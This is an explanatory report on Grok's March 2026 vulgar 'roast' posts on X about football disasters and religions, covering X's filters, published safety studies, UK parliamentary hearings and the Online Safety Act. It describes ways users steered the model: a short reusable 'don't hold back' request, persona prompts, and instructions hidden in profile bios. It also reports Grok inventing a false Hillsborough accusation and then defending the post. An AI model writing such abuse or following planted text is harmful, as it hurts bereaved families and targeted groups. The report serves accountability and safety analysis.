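Users have been able to call Grok into a thread by tagging it since March 2025. heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported at the launch that, by Grok's own account, people could continue the exchange without tagging it again, though Grok ignored the outlet's attempt to do so. A request passes through four steps:

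1. A user tags the @grok account. X can limit who may ask and how often. In August 2025 it gave unpaid accounts tighter limits than paid ones, according to Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*.
2. X's software gathers the request and the thread around it. A filter on incoming requests can stop one here, before the model reads it.
3. The model reads this material with its system prompt and writes a reply. Its training or the system prompt may lead it to refuse, or to write something milder.
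4. The account posts the reply. A filter can check the finished text first, but once the post is up, X can only delete it.

Grok may read more than the request and the thread. According to X's help page, Grok can search public posts and the web, and X may share a user's profile, posts and past exchanges with xAI to personalise the answers. In August 2026, IBTimes UK reported that users had used text in their profile bios to make Grok post offensive messages. A request and its reply on X may therefore not show everything that produced the reply.

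Outsiders also can't easily tell which safeguard worked or failed. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals by a request filter, by the model itself and by a filter on finished text. In a test of 7,664 prompts on Anthropic's Opus 5, the request filter stopped 794 and the model refused another 790. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 had no blocks from a request filter. Filters also have a drawback, since 517 of the 794 prompts that the Opus 5 filter stopped came from a set that others had labelled harmless.

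xAI describes some of its own safeguards in model cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a model. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists child sexual abuse material among the subjects of its filters. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated a month after the roasts, reports an input filter that refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Filters like these look for a forbidden subject, and a request for "a vulgar post about Liverpool fc" doesn't contain one. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company also used the system prompt as a safeguard, on top of safety training. A careless edit to the prompt can therefore remove a protection.

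Less is known about the last check before posting. When xAI announced its ban on hate speech in July 2025, The Decoder noted that Grok was either not responding or replying only with images, so the company could stop the account from posting text. Blocking hateful jokes while allowing rude ones is much harder. If xAI built a filter to do that, and it was still running in March 2026, it missed the posts about Islam and Hinduism.

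It isn't possible to show which system prompt Grok was using that month. As of September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed the last update to the published prompts as 18 November 2025. Either xAI left the prompt unchanged for ten months while releasing new models, or the public copy was out of date. The second seems more likely because xAI updated the copy manually, a practice Willison had criticised.

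### Why a roast request looks like ordinary work

In xAI's own tests, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of requests that broke the company's safety policy, as judged by a second model. Grok 4.20's reported violation rate was 0.00, rising to 0.01 or 0.02 when the tests added a "jailbreak", wording designed to get past a model's restraints. These low rates are hard to reconcile with the March posts, unless the tests contained few requests like the ones people were making.

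The roast requests may have worked because safety training tends to concentrate on requests with an obviously harmful purpose, which models have become good at spotting. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which tested Grok 4.20 among other models, reports that models declined about 95% of requests about violent crimes and 91% of those about suicide and self-harm. A roast request looks harmless, since most roasts are jokes among friends, and whether it does any harm depends largely on the name the user puts in.

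The genre also changes what counts as a good response, since a roast is meant to exaggerate the most embarrassing thing about its target. For a politician, that is probably a broken promise or a scandal. When asked to roast a football club, a model trained on years of online abuse between fans may well mention the club's worst disaster. If the user hadn't brought up Munich, this could explain why Grok did.

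Asking for vulgarity then pushes the model towards bigoted source material, because a lot of the online text that combines swearing with the name of a religion is bigotry, though some is affectionate satire. Some of the bigoted text may have come from X itself, which can share public posts with xAI for training, according to its help page. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told PolitiFact in 2025 that such posts could be full of misinformation and conspiracy theories. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* suggested that Grok's antisemitic posts that July reflected changes in X's user base. Nobody outside xAI can measure how much X posts influence Grok. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing which usage data it trains on.

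A model that is unsure about a request can often write a mild version, which most users will accept. A user who adds "don't hold back" rules out that compromise by saying in advance that a mild version will be a failure. A human comedian would probably take the phrase as permission to be rude but not to invent a killing, though the request doesn't state that limit.

Several researchers had noticed the general problem before March. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) warns that jokes written by language models can amplify stereotypes or introduce toxic language that passes as playful. The best evidence about Grok comes from *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which covers 182,707 threads involving the @grok account from March to early October 2025. The researchers ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, and three people then read the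 366 replies it flagged, or 0.09% of the total.

Toxic replies rarely came unprompted. Usually, either the user had told Grok to play a character or Grok had copied the user's aggressive tone. One user asked it to translate a message of condolence to Nepal after deadly rains, adding curse words and writing as the rapper Snoop Dogg, and Grok did so. The reply made the condolences comic, though it didn't insult the dead. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the model treats a style as a valid instruction that overrides the usual rules on content. Deshpande and colleagues had described a similar weakness in 2023, when they had ChatGPT play various characters. xAI itself had blamed tone-matching for the posts of July 2025.

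Refusing the requests would also have conflicted with how X markets Grok, since X's help page advertises an assistant with "a rebellious streak" that can answer almost any question.

### One request, three targets

A user could reuse the request "Write a vulgar roast of this target, and don't hold back" by changing only the target each time.

Most of a roast of a serving prime minister is easy to defend as satire of the powerful. Truth matters mainly where the roast makes a specific allegation, such as bribe-taking, over which the prime minister can consider suing for defamation. So a roast could be as crude as possible about the haircut, the speeches and the polling, provided it left out invented accusations.

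When the target is a religion, the request becomes ambiguous, because "roast this religion" might mean its doctrines or its followers, and roasting the followers does much more harm. Truth is also harder to check, because claims about what hundreds of millions of people are like are usually too vague to disprove, even when they are plainly unfair. A religion can't sue for defamation, so the legal question shifts to hate speech and, in some countries, blasphemy or insult to religious values. Those laws vary a great deal by country, and a post on X is by default visible in many countries at once.

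The usual excuse for a roast is that its targets are powerful and can reply. That excuse doesn't apply to people who died in a disaster, and the harm falls on survivors and relatives. The facts are often well established, because disasters tend to produce inquests, inquiries and court judgments, and a model could check a claim about the cause against these. The law may help less than expected. In England and the United States the dead can't be defamed, and people caught in the same crush need not share a protected characteristic. Other offences may apply, as they have in prosecutions for tragedy chanting.

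A filter that looked only for "vulgar" and "don't hold back" would treat these three requests alike. It would block a lot of legitimate satire, and a user could avoid it by using a synonym. A rule based on protected characteristics would catch some of the religious abuse but none of the abuse of disaster victims. A better safeguard has to identify the target and apply a different test in each case. Current language models can do this, but their training or system prompt has to make them do it before they write any jokes.

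A roast of a Hindu prime minister can turn into abuse of Hindus halfway through a sentence, which is a reason to check the finished text as well as the request.

### What publication added

Most of Grok's replies reach very few people, so the fact that it posts in public does not by itself explain why the abuse spread. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) took a random sample of 169,137 requests and replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025. The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes. Mei and colleagues studied 41,735 interactions between August and November 2025 and checked the replies again after 48 hours. Half the replies had 20 views or fewer, while the posts that began the threads had a median of 39,304 views.

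Mei and colleagues found a mean of 147 views per reply, about seven times the median, so a small number of replies drew a large share of the views. Grok's replies averaged fewer than one like in their sample. In the threads collected by Migliarini and colleagues, Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes and people's own replies averaged 54.5. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour busy or controversial threads, which could account for some of the gap in Grok's likes between the two samples.

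Timing gives jokes one advantage in finding an audience. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, users who wanted something humorous called on Grok a median of 16 minutes after the post they were answering. Those who wanted a fact checked did so after about six hours, when much of the audience had presumably moved on.

Having an audience also changes why people ask. In the private app, a vulgar roast of Rangers amuses one Celtic supporter. On X, other Celtic supporters can enjoy it too, and it can annoy Rangers supporters, which is what some users want. People were already using Grok in their arguments. Mei and colleagues classified 18.9% of interactions as attempts to get support for the user's side of an argument. They also saw users ask Grok to tell off someone who had posted hate speech, which it usually did.

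Anyone reading a thread could also copy the request, which was a short sentence in plain English, and reuse it by changing the name. Many other jailbreaks are long and stop working once the developer notices them. The reported requests about Liverpool and Rangers both included the words "don't hold back", which is consistent with people copying each other. But the phrase is common, and Musk had been recommending similar ones since at least December, so two examples are weak evidence of copying.

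Rivalry probably also helped the requests spread. A supporter who saw Grok mock their own club's dead could retaliate within seconds by asking it to mock a rival's. Nearly every football club has a rival whose fans already know which subject hurts most. But no one has published the order in which the football requests appeared, or the order of those about Islam and Hinduism, so it is a guess in both cases that one group was responding to the other.

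Finally, X was dealing with the posts after they had appeared. Harris reported that X deleted the ones Sky News had flagged, but Grok's median response time in Bobek and colleagues' sample was 2.68 minutes, and a complaint takes much longer to write, send and process. Community Notes, X's other means of correction, is slower still. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and a note becomes visible once people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Among the posts that users asked Grok about and that eventually got a note, the median wait was 21 hours. Posts that attracted requests for humour seldom got one. These figures describe the posts people asked about rather than Grok's replies, but they give little reason to think that volunteers would have caught a false roast in time.

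### How Grok compares with other chatbots

Grok published the March posts, and it may also have been more willing than other chatbots to write them. The available comparisons mostly suggest that it was more compliant than its main rivals, though none of those comparisons used the March requests.

The most relevant study is from the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 exchanges that researchers ran between August and October 2025, on 37 subtopics of anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist material. The researchers tried to imitate ordinary users, and both people and AI systems graded the answers. Grok came last with 21 points out of 100, according to the Jewish News Syndicate, behind Llama (31), Gemini (49), DeepSeek (50), ChatGPT (57) and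 Claude (80).

The ADL gave models more credit for refusing a hateful task and explaining why, but it also tested whether they could recognise and rebut hateful claims, so Grok's score isn't a refusal rate. People also disagree about which criticisms of Zionism are antisemitic, and a different view would change some grades. Still, Grok was far enough behind that even fairly large changes in the grading would probably leave it near the bottom.

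The ADL also found that the six models did best on survey questions and worst when asked to summarise documents, where some supplied arguments for hateful theories without any warning. Some also wrote such claims into scripts for YouTube personalities. A model that rejects a claim when asked about it directly may repeat it in a writing task, such as a roast.

Microsoft, which sells access to Grok through its Azure cloud service, reached a similar view of one version. Microsoft's *Grok 4.20 Reasoning* states that the company's tests found the model less safe than others it had evaluated and offered in the same way, with a higher risk of hateful content and of successful jailbreaks. This is useful evidence because Microsoft has a commercial interest in selling the model and its customers use it outside X, away from angry threads. The finding fits poorly with xAI's near-zero violation rates,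 though the two companies may have counted different things as violations.

*DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write fallacious arguments. Grok 4.3 refused 0.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 refused 52.8%. In 68.9% of cases, Grok wrote the argument without a disclaimer or a label saying it was a fallacy. Writing a bad argument on request is often harmless, and one of the other models refused almost as rarely, so this shows a general tendency to comply rather than a specific tendency toward abuse.

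*Blind Refusal* (2026) tested models on requests for help getting around rules, some of them unjust or absurd. Grok-4 helped 54% of the time, more than any other model tested. Helping was arguably right for many of those rules, so the control cases, where nothing was wrong with the rule, are more informative. Grok-4 still helped with 33.5% of those, while no other model helped with more than 10%. The smaller Grok-4-fast helped with only 5.3%, much like its competitors. Two models from the same company can evidently behave very differently, so it matters which one was answering on X in March.

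### Four explanations

Hostile users are part of any explanation, because someone had to ask for each of these posts, but there is little sign that such hostility was new. Bobek and colleagues classed 0.4% of requests in spring 2025 as harassment. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, an unusually busy one, and Grok normally answered about 62% of such posts. If 0.4% of requests were still harassment, Grok answered about 18,000 harassing requests that week. The true number could be higher, since many people would class a request for a vulgar roast as humour, which made up 9.9% of the spring sample.

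Hostility also does better at explaining the targets than the content, such as the false claim that Grok added about Hillsborough.

A permissive model would explain that, and the ADL and Microsoft results support this explanation. The main evidence against it is that toxic replies were rare in 2025. Of the 366 that Migliarini and colleagues found, most were obscene or generally rude, and Detoxify classed none as an attack on someone's identity. Judging by those replies, Grok would swear on request but wouldn't abuse people for their religion.

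However, the dataset contains no identity attacks, even though the collection period includes 8 July 2025, when the @grok account praised Hitler. The team sampled less in July, and they warn that X may have deleted the worst posts before they could collect them. A dataset that missed those posts could easily have missed others, so the zero is not good evidence that there were no identity attacks.

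The episode became a scandal because Grok's replies were public. Llama scored almost as badly as Grok in the ADL's tests, but Bobek and colleagues note that Meta's assistant on Instagram mostly answers in private, so normally only one person would see an abusive reply there. Replying in public may also have affected what Grok wrote, though this is less clear. The @grok account has its own system prompt and reads the thread, and both can make the model more likely to match the tone of an argument already under way. A private chat has no thread unless the user pastes one in.

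The case for a recent model change is weaker, since it rests mainly on the timing of the Grok 4.20 beta. Grok was already swearing on request a year earlier. Results on xAI's own refusal tests also improved between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, although the company reported an "answer rate" for one and a "violation rate" for the other, so the two may not be comparable. But the gap between Grok-4 and Grok-4-fast shows that changing the model could have made a large difference. The new model probably wasn't necessary for the trend, but it may have made the replies worse.

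Fairly simple experiments would help separate these explanations. Each would repeat the wording of the March requests many times, because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time.

| Where to put the March requests | If the abuse appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's private app | Grok is permissive with or without an audience | The system prompt, filters or threads of the @grok account made the difference |
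| Other chatbots | The roast format works on models generally, and Grok stood out because it posts in public | Grok is unusually permissive |
| The model before Grok 4.20, with the same system prompt | The new model wasn't necessary | The new model contributed |
| The @grok account, from new accounts with no history | Users' hostility mattered mainly for the request itself | The users' profiles or past posts shaped the replies |

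X's logs would be more informative than any of these. They should show which model and system prompt produced each reply, and whether a filter checked it. They could also show whether people had seen someone else's roast before asking for their own, which is the best available test of imitation. They would also give the refusal rate, which Sky News did not report. Unanswered requests are a poor measure of refusals because Grok left about 38% of requests unanswered in ordinary months.

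Without the logs, outside researchers can only test the current version of Grok. xAI had moved on to Grok 4.3 by August 2026 and may have changed the system prompt or the filters several times since March. If Grok refused all of these requests today, that could be because xAI had fixed the problem, and researchers would learn very little about which model or safeguard originally failed.

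## What X removed, blocked and investigated

X had the logs that could explain the posts. On Sunday 8 March, Rob Harris of Sky News said in a video Sky posted on X that the company and its safety teams were urgently investigating Grok's part in the posts. The written versions of his report carried by Sky Sports and a local radio station do not mention an investigation.

X and xAI gave Reuters no immediate comment that day. Early on Sunday afternoon, Vurley reported the investigation as fact, attributed the details of its scope to Sky and noted that xAI had made no public statement. By Monday, Inside World Football had reported only that X was "understood to be reviewing the issue". These reports may all come from Harris, so they don't corroborate one another. The first on-the-record confirmation came on Monday afternoon, when a committee of MPs questioned an X executive.

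### Which posts came down

Press reports differed on which posts had been deleted. On Sunday afternoon Harris reported that X had deleted the posts Sky flagged, though Liverpool was still trying to get the Hillsborough post removed. Vurley's article, updated at 2:46 pm, said the football posts were reportedly still visible. Sports Illustrated later wrote that the posts the two clubs had complained about came down that Sunday. On Monday Inside World Football reported that some posts had been removed after the clubs complained but others were still up.

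These accounts mostly fit together if they concern different posts at different times. Probably, by mid-afternoon X had deleted the posts Sky had flagged, and by the end of the day it had deleted those the clubs had reported, but it left up others that nobody with much influence had complained about. Inside World Football did not identify the remaining posts, so it may have been relying on coverage from the day before. Even so, Elliott's statement that X had deleted "many" of the posts is safer than saying it had deleted all of them.

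Every deletion that reporters could explain followed a complaint. X also has automated systems that are supposed to find such posts without a complaint. Wifredo Fernández, X's director of global government affairs, described them to MPs in a letter of 24 April, *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (2026). The software scores a post on how likely it is to break the rules. A high score typically triggers automatic action, and a lower score sends the post to a human reviewer.

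The published cases include only Grok posts that stayed up long enough for somebody to notice, so they can't show how many others these systems caught. If X had removed a post within a minute or two, journalists would probably never have seen it.

Relying on complaints also favours people who can get X's attention, which is difficult even for Parliament. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, told Fernández that her committee had struggled to find anyone at X in Britain who would take reports of manipulation on the platform. He offered himself and a shared email address as contacts.

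### The evidence of 9 March

That exchange took place at a hearing on foreign disinformation, where Fernández appeared with executives from TikTok and Meta. Grok came up only near the end, when the MP Edward Morello raised the sexualised images of January. Fernández replied that X had been working to give its systems "the most robust guardrails available". Thornberry then raised the new posts, in question 426 of the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026). She said a scandal had broken that morning over the use of AI to generate "appalling and offensive messages to Hillsborough victims".

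Fernández said he understood that there had been "some unacceptable generated responses". He said X had "actioned those posts in accordance with our policies" and that its engineering teams were investigating so that it would not happen again. Thornberry did not ask a follow-up question and moved on to the National Security Act.

She had the timing slightly wrong, since JOE dates the Liverpool post to Saturday, and Fernández did not correct her. She had asked about Hillsborough, so "those posts" most naturally means the posts about Hillsborough. Carroll wrote that MPs had asked Fernández about "the recent spate of posts", and described the abuse of Islam and Hinduism just before quoting his answer. A reader of that article could easily think X had told Parliament it was dealing with all the posts. Fernández may have meant that, and X may well have removed posts about religion among those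 Sky flagged, but his answer did not explicitly cover them.

"Actioned" is also vague. In the April letter, Fernández listed X's enforcement actions as removing content, suspending accounts, restricting visibility and softer measures such as labels. Earlier in the hearing, Thornberry had asked whether X had finally closed some 1,300 accounts that posed as Scottish nationalists but were run from Iran. Fernández answered that X had "actioned a number of accounts" and that he did not have the figure to hand. For the Hillsborough post, the word probably meant deletion, given what Sports Illustrated reported.

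Harris had said that safety teams were investigating, whereas Fernández said that engineers were. Fernández explained at a later hearing that X's safety organisation, which enforces the rules on posts, is separate from engineering but works with it on enforcement tools. Engineers are better placed to find out why Grok wrote the posts, so an investigation by them would be more useful. But xAI makes Grok, and Fernández did not specify whether "our engineering teams" included xAI's. He was also relaying what colleagues had told him, and he replied "Right" two weeks later when the MP Kit Malthouse suggested that he presumably had no role in X's policy decisions.

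### Signs of a block

A word filter may have blocked the "vulgar" requests that went unanswered that weekend, as Harris suggested. A filter is a plausible first response because engineers can switch it on within minutes, without retraining the model. But Grok leaves many ordinary requests unanswered too, and Harris reported that X had announced no change to its protections around "vulgar" requests.

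If there was a block on roasts in general, it had ended by 10 March, when Grok roasted the Swiss finance minister on request. A narrower block, on particular words or on subjects such as Hillsborough, remains possible. Someone could have tested for a word filter at the time by sending the same request several times, then sending it again with "vulgar" changed to "filthy" or "crude". If only the original wording went unanswered, a word filter would be the likely reason. Neither Harris nor anyone else is known to have tried this.

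The company had reacted more visibly to earlier failures. In July 2025 xAI froze the @grok account, and in January 2026 X announced limits on images of real people. Those limits at first varied by country, but Fernández told MPs on 24 March that X had since disabled the undressing of people in images worldwide. That change followed a threat by the British government to ban the site. X has announced nothing comparable for abusive text, which is harder to restrict in this way because no single feature produces it.

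### What MPs asked on 24 March

Two weeks later, MPs had a second chance to ask what the engineers had found, when Fernández appeared before a different committee, Science, Innovation and Technology, with executives from TikTok, Meta and Google. *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026), the transcript of that session, records 125 questions. Several concern Grok, but nobody raised the roasts, Hillsborough or the posts about religions.

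The MPs were more concerned with harm to women and children. Emily Darlington said Grok had given step-by-step directions when asked how a stalker would follow an ex-partner. Fernández offered to take the study back to his team. Darlington replied, "we do not want to be asking you questions after the fact", and asked what X was doing at the design stage. The same complaint applies to the roasts, which X also dealt with after they appeared.

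Allison Gardner asked about tools that can be used maliciously. Fernández referred her to xAI's model cards and its published approach to managing risk. "But it did not work though, did it?" she said. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, moved the questioning to Google before Fernández could answer.

Freddie van Mierlo asked whether the platforms scan material as users upload it. Fernández said that it depended on what X was filtering for. He gave the example of child sexual abuse material, which X checks against databases of known images by hash-matching. A hash is a kind of digital fingerprint, so this method can detect copies of images already in a database but not an insult that Grok has just written. To do that, X would need software that assesses the meaning of new text, and Fernández did not mention any that checks Grok's replies before they appear.

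Malthouse asked who decides X's policies. Fernández first pointed to the safety team and its written rules. After several more questions, he agreed that Musk was directly involved in producing the rules, "as any leader of a company would be". Musk also controls xAI, and he had done the most to promote vulgar roasts, telling people for months to ask Grok for them. Any proposal to restrict the roasts would probably have needed his approval. This doesn't show that anyone made such a proposal or that Musk blocked one.

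### The letter of 24 April

In his letter, Fernández answered questions left over from the second hearing, including one about the safeguards that stop Grok from being used to facilitate violence against women and girls. His answer to that question is the fullest account X has given MPs of the rules that apply to Grok. It contains no findings about the March posts, and the committee had not asked for any.

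He wrote that the X Rules cover anything shared on the site, including posts by "xAI's @Grok account". The rules prohibit abuse, harassment, and attacks on people based on protected characteristics. Penalties can include removing the content and suspending the account. X's own rules therefore allow it to suspend @grok for violations. There is no report that X did so in March, and the account was taking roast requests again within two days of Sky's first story.

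The rule on protected characteristics, as Fernández summarised it, covers attacks on people, so it would apply to abuse of Muslims or Hindus but less clearly to profanity about a religion's doctrines. Posts mocking the dead of Hillsborough or Munich would have to come under the rule on abuse and harassment. Fernández did not tell either committee which policies X had applied when it "actioned" the posts.

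He was less direct about the model itself, writing that "X understands" that xAI uses safety training, system prompts with a basic refusal policy, and filters for "certain risk categories", which he did not name. The phrasing is odd because X and xAI have the same owner, and it means that X was passing on a description of these safeguards without vouching for them.

Fernández describes the refusal policy as covering requests that "indicate an intent to cause serious harm". Someone who asks for a vulgar post about a rival football club shows an intent to offend, which most people would not call serious harm. Grok could therefore have followed the policy exactly and still written the posts. In that case, the failure was in what xAI had decided to refuse, and users did not need to trick Grok. But the letter was a reply about violence against women, so xAI may have other instructions on hateful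 content that Fernández did not mention.

The committee published the letter on 17 June, according to its page *Correspondence from X* (2026), nearly eight weeks after its date.

### After the hearings

Neither X nor xAI is known to have published the results of the investigation. xAI released a technical explanation within four days of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, but this time it may not have found such a definite cause. If Grok wrote the roasts because it generally does what users ask, there was no faulty update to delete, and an honest report would have had to discuss how permissive xAI wants the chatbot to be.

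Parliament did not obtain the results either, as far as its records show. Beyond the Vote, a website that lists material from parliamentary inquiries, has no correspondence from the Foreign Affairs Committee's inquiry dated after 25 February, and so no follow-up letter about question 426. As of late May, UK Parliament's *Wifredo Fernández*, a list of his transcripts, included only the two March sessions.

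The public copy of Grok's system prompt is no help, because xAI left it untouched for months on either side of the roasts.

Grok's later behaviour is better evidence, and it suggests that xAI did not ban vulgar roasts. Grok still wrote one about Billie Eilish for Musk in late August, though its first attempt was mild, which could reflect a more cautious model. That was one exchange, and Musk is not a typical user. People also reportedly planted text in their profile bios that month to make Grok post offensive messages. They may have done this because direct requests had stopped working, or because hiding the instruction made the result funnier. Neither case involved a religion or a disaster, so xAI may have restricted those subjects and left other roasts alone.

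On 20 October Sir Ian Cheshire, the chair of Ofcom, named X as an early example of a company that "has changed" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). He was talking about online safety regulation as a whole, and his remark doesn't show that anyone had changed how Grok handled roasts.

Outsiders could check part of this. In March, Fernández told Onwurah that she could use X's data service for researchers to count how often an offensive word had appeared on the site. A researcher could use it to search the @grok account's replies from before and after 8 March for the same offensive words. X charges for the service by usage. Any posts X had deleted would probably be missing from the results, which would make the weekend of the roasts look milder than it was.

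In October SpaceX, which owns X and xAI, testified at a New York City Council meeting on AI safety only after missing an earlier one and receiving a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026). In Britain, Onwurah told the companies in March that she expected them back within a year.

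## Whether the posts broke British law, and what Ofcom did

MPs could question X, but Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act. By early December 2026, Ofcom had not announced a case about the roasts. Some of the posts would probably have been illegal if a user had written them, but it is less clear whether the Act covers text that a platform's own chatbot writes and publishes.

On Sunday 8 March, a spokesperson for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Sky News that the posts were "sickening and irresponsible" and went "against British values and decency". According to Harris, the spokesperson added that the Act covers "chatbots that enable users to share content", which must prevent illegal content "including hatred and abusive material". Hatred and abuse are illegal only in some circumstances, and the department did not say that any particular post was illegal.

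Ofcom said it was aware of the posts. In a statement published in *'Sickening'*, an article on the football site Goal, it restated companies' duties under the Act. Goal also reported that Ofcom might take "enforcement action" if required. The headline described Grok as "facing action from UK government", but neither Ofcom nor the government had announced any action.

### What the Act requires of X

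The Act's duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the page for its case about Grok's sexualised images, sets them out. X must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes several kinds of threat, abuse and hatred. It must minimise how long such content stays up, and take it down swiftly once it knows about it. It must also give users an easy way to report illegal content, and must act on their complaints.

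These duties mostly concern a company's systems, so one illegal post doesn't prove a breach. Within about a day, X deleted the posts that Sky News and the clubs had reported. This helps its case on removal but doesn't prove compliance, because X is also supposed to prevent people from seeing illegal content in the first place.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious continuing cases, it can also ask a court to make advertisers or payment providers withdraw from a site, or to make internet providers block it in the UK. The court must find the order proportionate and necessary to prevent significant harm. A weekend of abusive posts, many of them soon deleted, would almost certainly not justify a block.

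Under section 59 of the Act, "illegal content" means content that amounts to a criminal offence. According to Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), content is not illegal merely because it is offensive, shocking or rude, and humour in poor taste "is not necessarily unlawful". That edition came out in June, after the roasts, but the basic test comes from the Act. Under section 192, a platform must treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that someone committed every element of an offence and no good reason to infer a defence. This is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a platform's decision to remove a post does not establish that the user committed a crime.

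A platform can also avoid deciding whether posts are illegal by removing them under its own rules, as long as those rules ban everything the law bans. So when Fernández told MPs that X had "actioned" posts under its policies, he was not admitting that they were illegal.

### Does the Act cover Grok's own posts?

On a social network, the definition of illegal content in the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers only "regulated user-generated content". A roast typed by a person qualifies. Whether a public reply from the @grok account qualifies depends on section 55, which counts a bot as a user if it interacts with users' content and "is not controlled by or on behalf of the provider". Grok interacts with users' content, but it may not meet the second condition because it belongs to the same group of companies as X.

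In *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, the law firm Taylor Wessing argues that posts from an account the provider controls are not user-generated content, whether a chatbot or a person writes them. If that is right, X would have a legal duty to remove an illegal post by a stranger's bot but not the same post by Grok. Parliament is unlikely to have intended this result.

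Ofcom could answer that the user generated the post. The Act includes content that a user generates through "an automated tool applied by the user", and someone who tags @grok and asks for a vulgar post about Liverpool is arguably applying a tool. Taylor Wessing notes that, for chatbots that users bring to a platform, the test is whether the user applied the tool, not whether the user controlled it. X could reply that the user never saw the text before it was published, could not edit it and did not own the account that posted it.

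Another part of section 55 gives X some support but doesn't settle the matter. Its definition of "provider content" includes material published through an automated tool that the provider makes available on its service. But that definition is used only for a separate rule about comments and reviews, and it doesn't apply where content is user-generated.

X may strengthen the case that the Act applies by distancing itself from Grok. Ofcom's case is against X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X, while xAI makes Grok. In his April letter, Fernández wrote of "xAI's @Grok account" and of safeguards that X "understands" xAI to use. If xAI controls the account for its own purposes, then X's provider doesn't, and the account may count as an ordinary user. X's lawyers would presumably argue that xAI runs the account on X's behalf, but X would then be accepting more responsibility for what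 the account writes.

Reason defended the company by arguing that Grok is merely a tool. That may be a good argument for blaming users, but it has a similar drawback under the Act. If Grok is a tool, its posts count as users' posts, and X has a duty to deal with illegal posts by its users.

Reposts are simpler, because Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) says that AI-generated content shared by users on a social network is treated the same as content written by people. Anyone who reposted the Hillsborough roast, or uploaded a screenshot of it, was therefore sharing user-generated content. Ofcom tells platforms to judge each repost separately, by the likely state of mind of the person who shared it. A Liverpool supporter who reposted the roast in disgust would be in a different position from a rival fan who reposted it to taunt people.

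The government's statement did not address this difficulty. X is a regulated service because its users can share content with each other, but that doesn't make everything on X regulated content. Ofcom appears to think the Act covers at least some of what Grok posts, since it opened its January case after reports that people were using the @grok account to create and share sexual images. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

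### Whose state of mind counts

Almost every relevant offence requires a particular state of mind, such as intending to cause distress or being aware that one's words may be abusive. Ofcom says that "Bots are not alive, so cannot commit offences", but under section 59 content from a bot can still amount to an offence. Under section 192, platforms must consider the state of mind of the person "who may be assumed to control the bot or tool", or of the actual controller if the platform knows who that is.

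Section 192 of the Act requires a platform to look for a chatbot's human controller, but the Act doesn't explain how to identify one when a user supplies the request and a company supplies the model, the system prompt and the account. Taylor Wessing slightly understates section 192 when it writes that the Act does not expressly settle whether a chatbot's actions belong to its provider or its user.

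If xAI is the controller, intent is hard to infer, because presumably nobody there read the posts before they appeared. The firm suggests that the case for intent is stronger when a bot follows fixed rules than when an AI model produces less predictable output. However, some offences require only awareness, and xAI knew in general terms that Grok would produce abuse on request. It is uncertain whether that general knowledge is enough for a particular post.

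If the user is the controller, a request for vulgarity about Hillsborough that adds "don't hold back" is good evidence that the user expected an abusive answer. It is weaker evidence that the user wanted Grok to blame Liverpool's supporters for the disaster, because Grok added that accusation.

### Football fans and tragedy chanting

Grok wrote, in defence of its Hillsborough post, that hate speech requires stirring up hatred against protected characteristics, and that football fans aren't protected. That is roughly correct for the stirring-up offences in England, which cover race, religion and sexual orientation under the Public Order Act 1986, but speech that isn't hate speech can still be illegal.

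Section 5 of the same Act makes it an offence to use threatening or abusive words, or display such writing, within the hearing or sight of someone likely to suffer harassment, alarm or distress. The offence doesn't require the victim to have a protected characteristic or the words to be aimed at a particular person. It is also a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, so X must take measures against content that amounts to it.

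Harris reported that the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crime in England and Wales, had been pursuing fans for chants mocking Hillsborough. Prosecutors have also used section 5 against written mockery, which is closer to a post on X than a chant is. In 2023 a Manchester United supporter who had worn a shirt mocking the Hillsborough dead to the FA Cup final pleaded guilty to displaying abusive writing. The court fined him £1,000 and banned him from football matches for four years.

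When a user raised the chanting cases, Grok answered that its post had a "different context". The contexts do differ, since people at a match can't easily get away from a chant, which may start a fight, while a reader can scroll past a post. Section 5 also doesn't apply when the person displaying the words and the person seeing them are both in homes. Ofcom thinks platforms can usually disregard this exception, because people routinely read posts on their phones while out.

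The person responsible must also have been aware that the words might be abusive. Ofcom says a platform can infer that awareness when the abuse would be very obvious to most people and the post is somewhere with wide reach. Reasonable conduct is a defence, and it is stronger when a post has some political or religious meaning. Mocking people who died in a crush has no such meaning, and Ofcom considers "gratuitously offensive" content unlikely to be reasonable.

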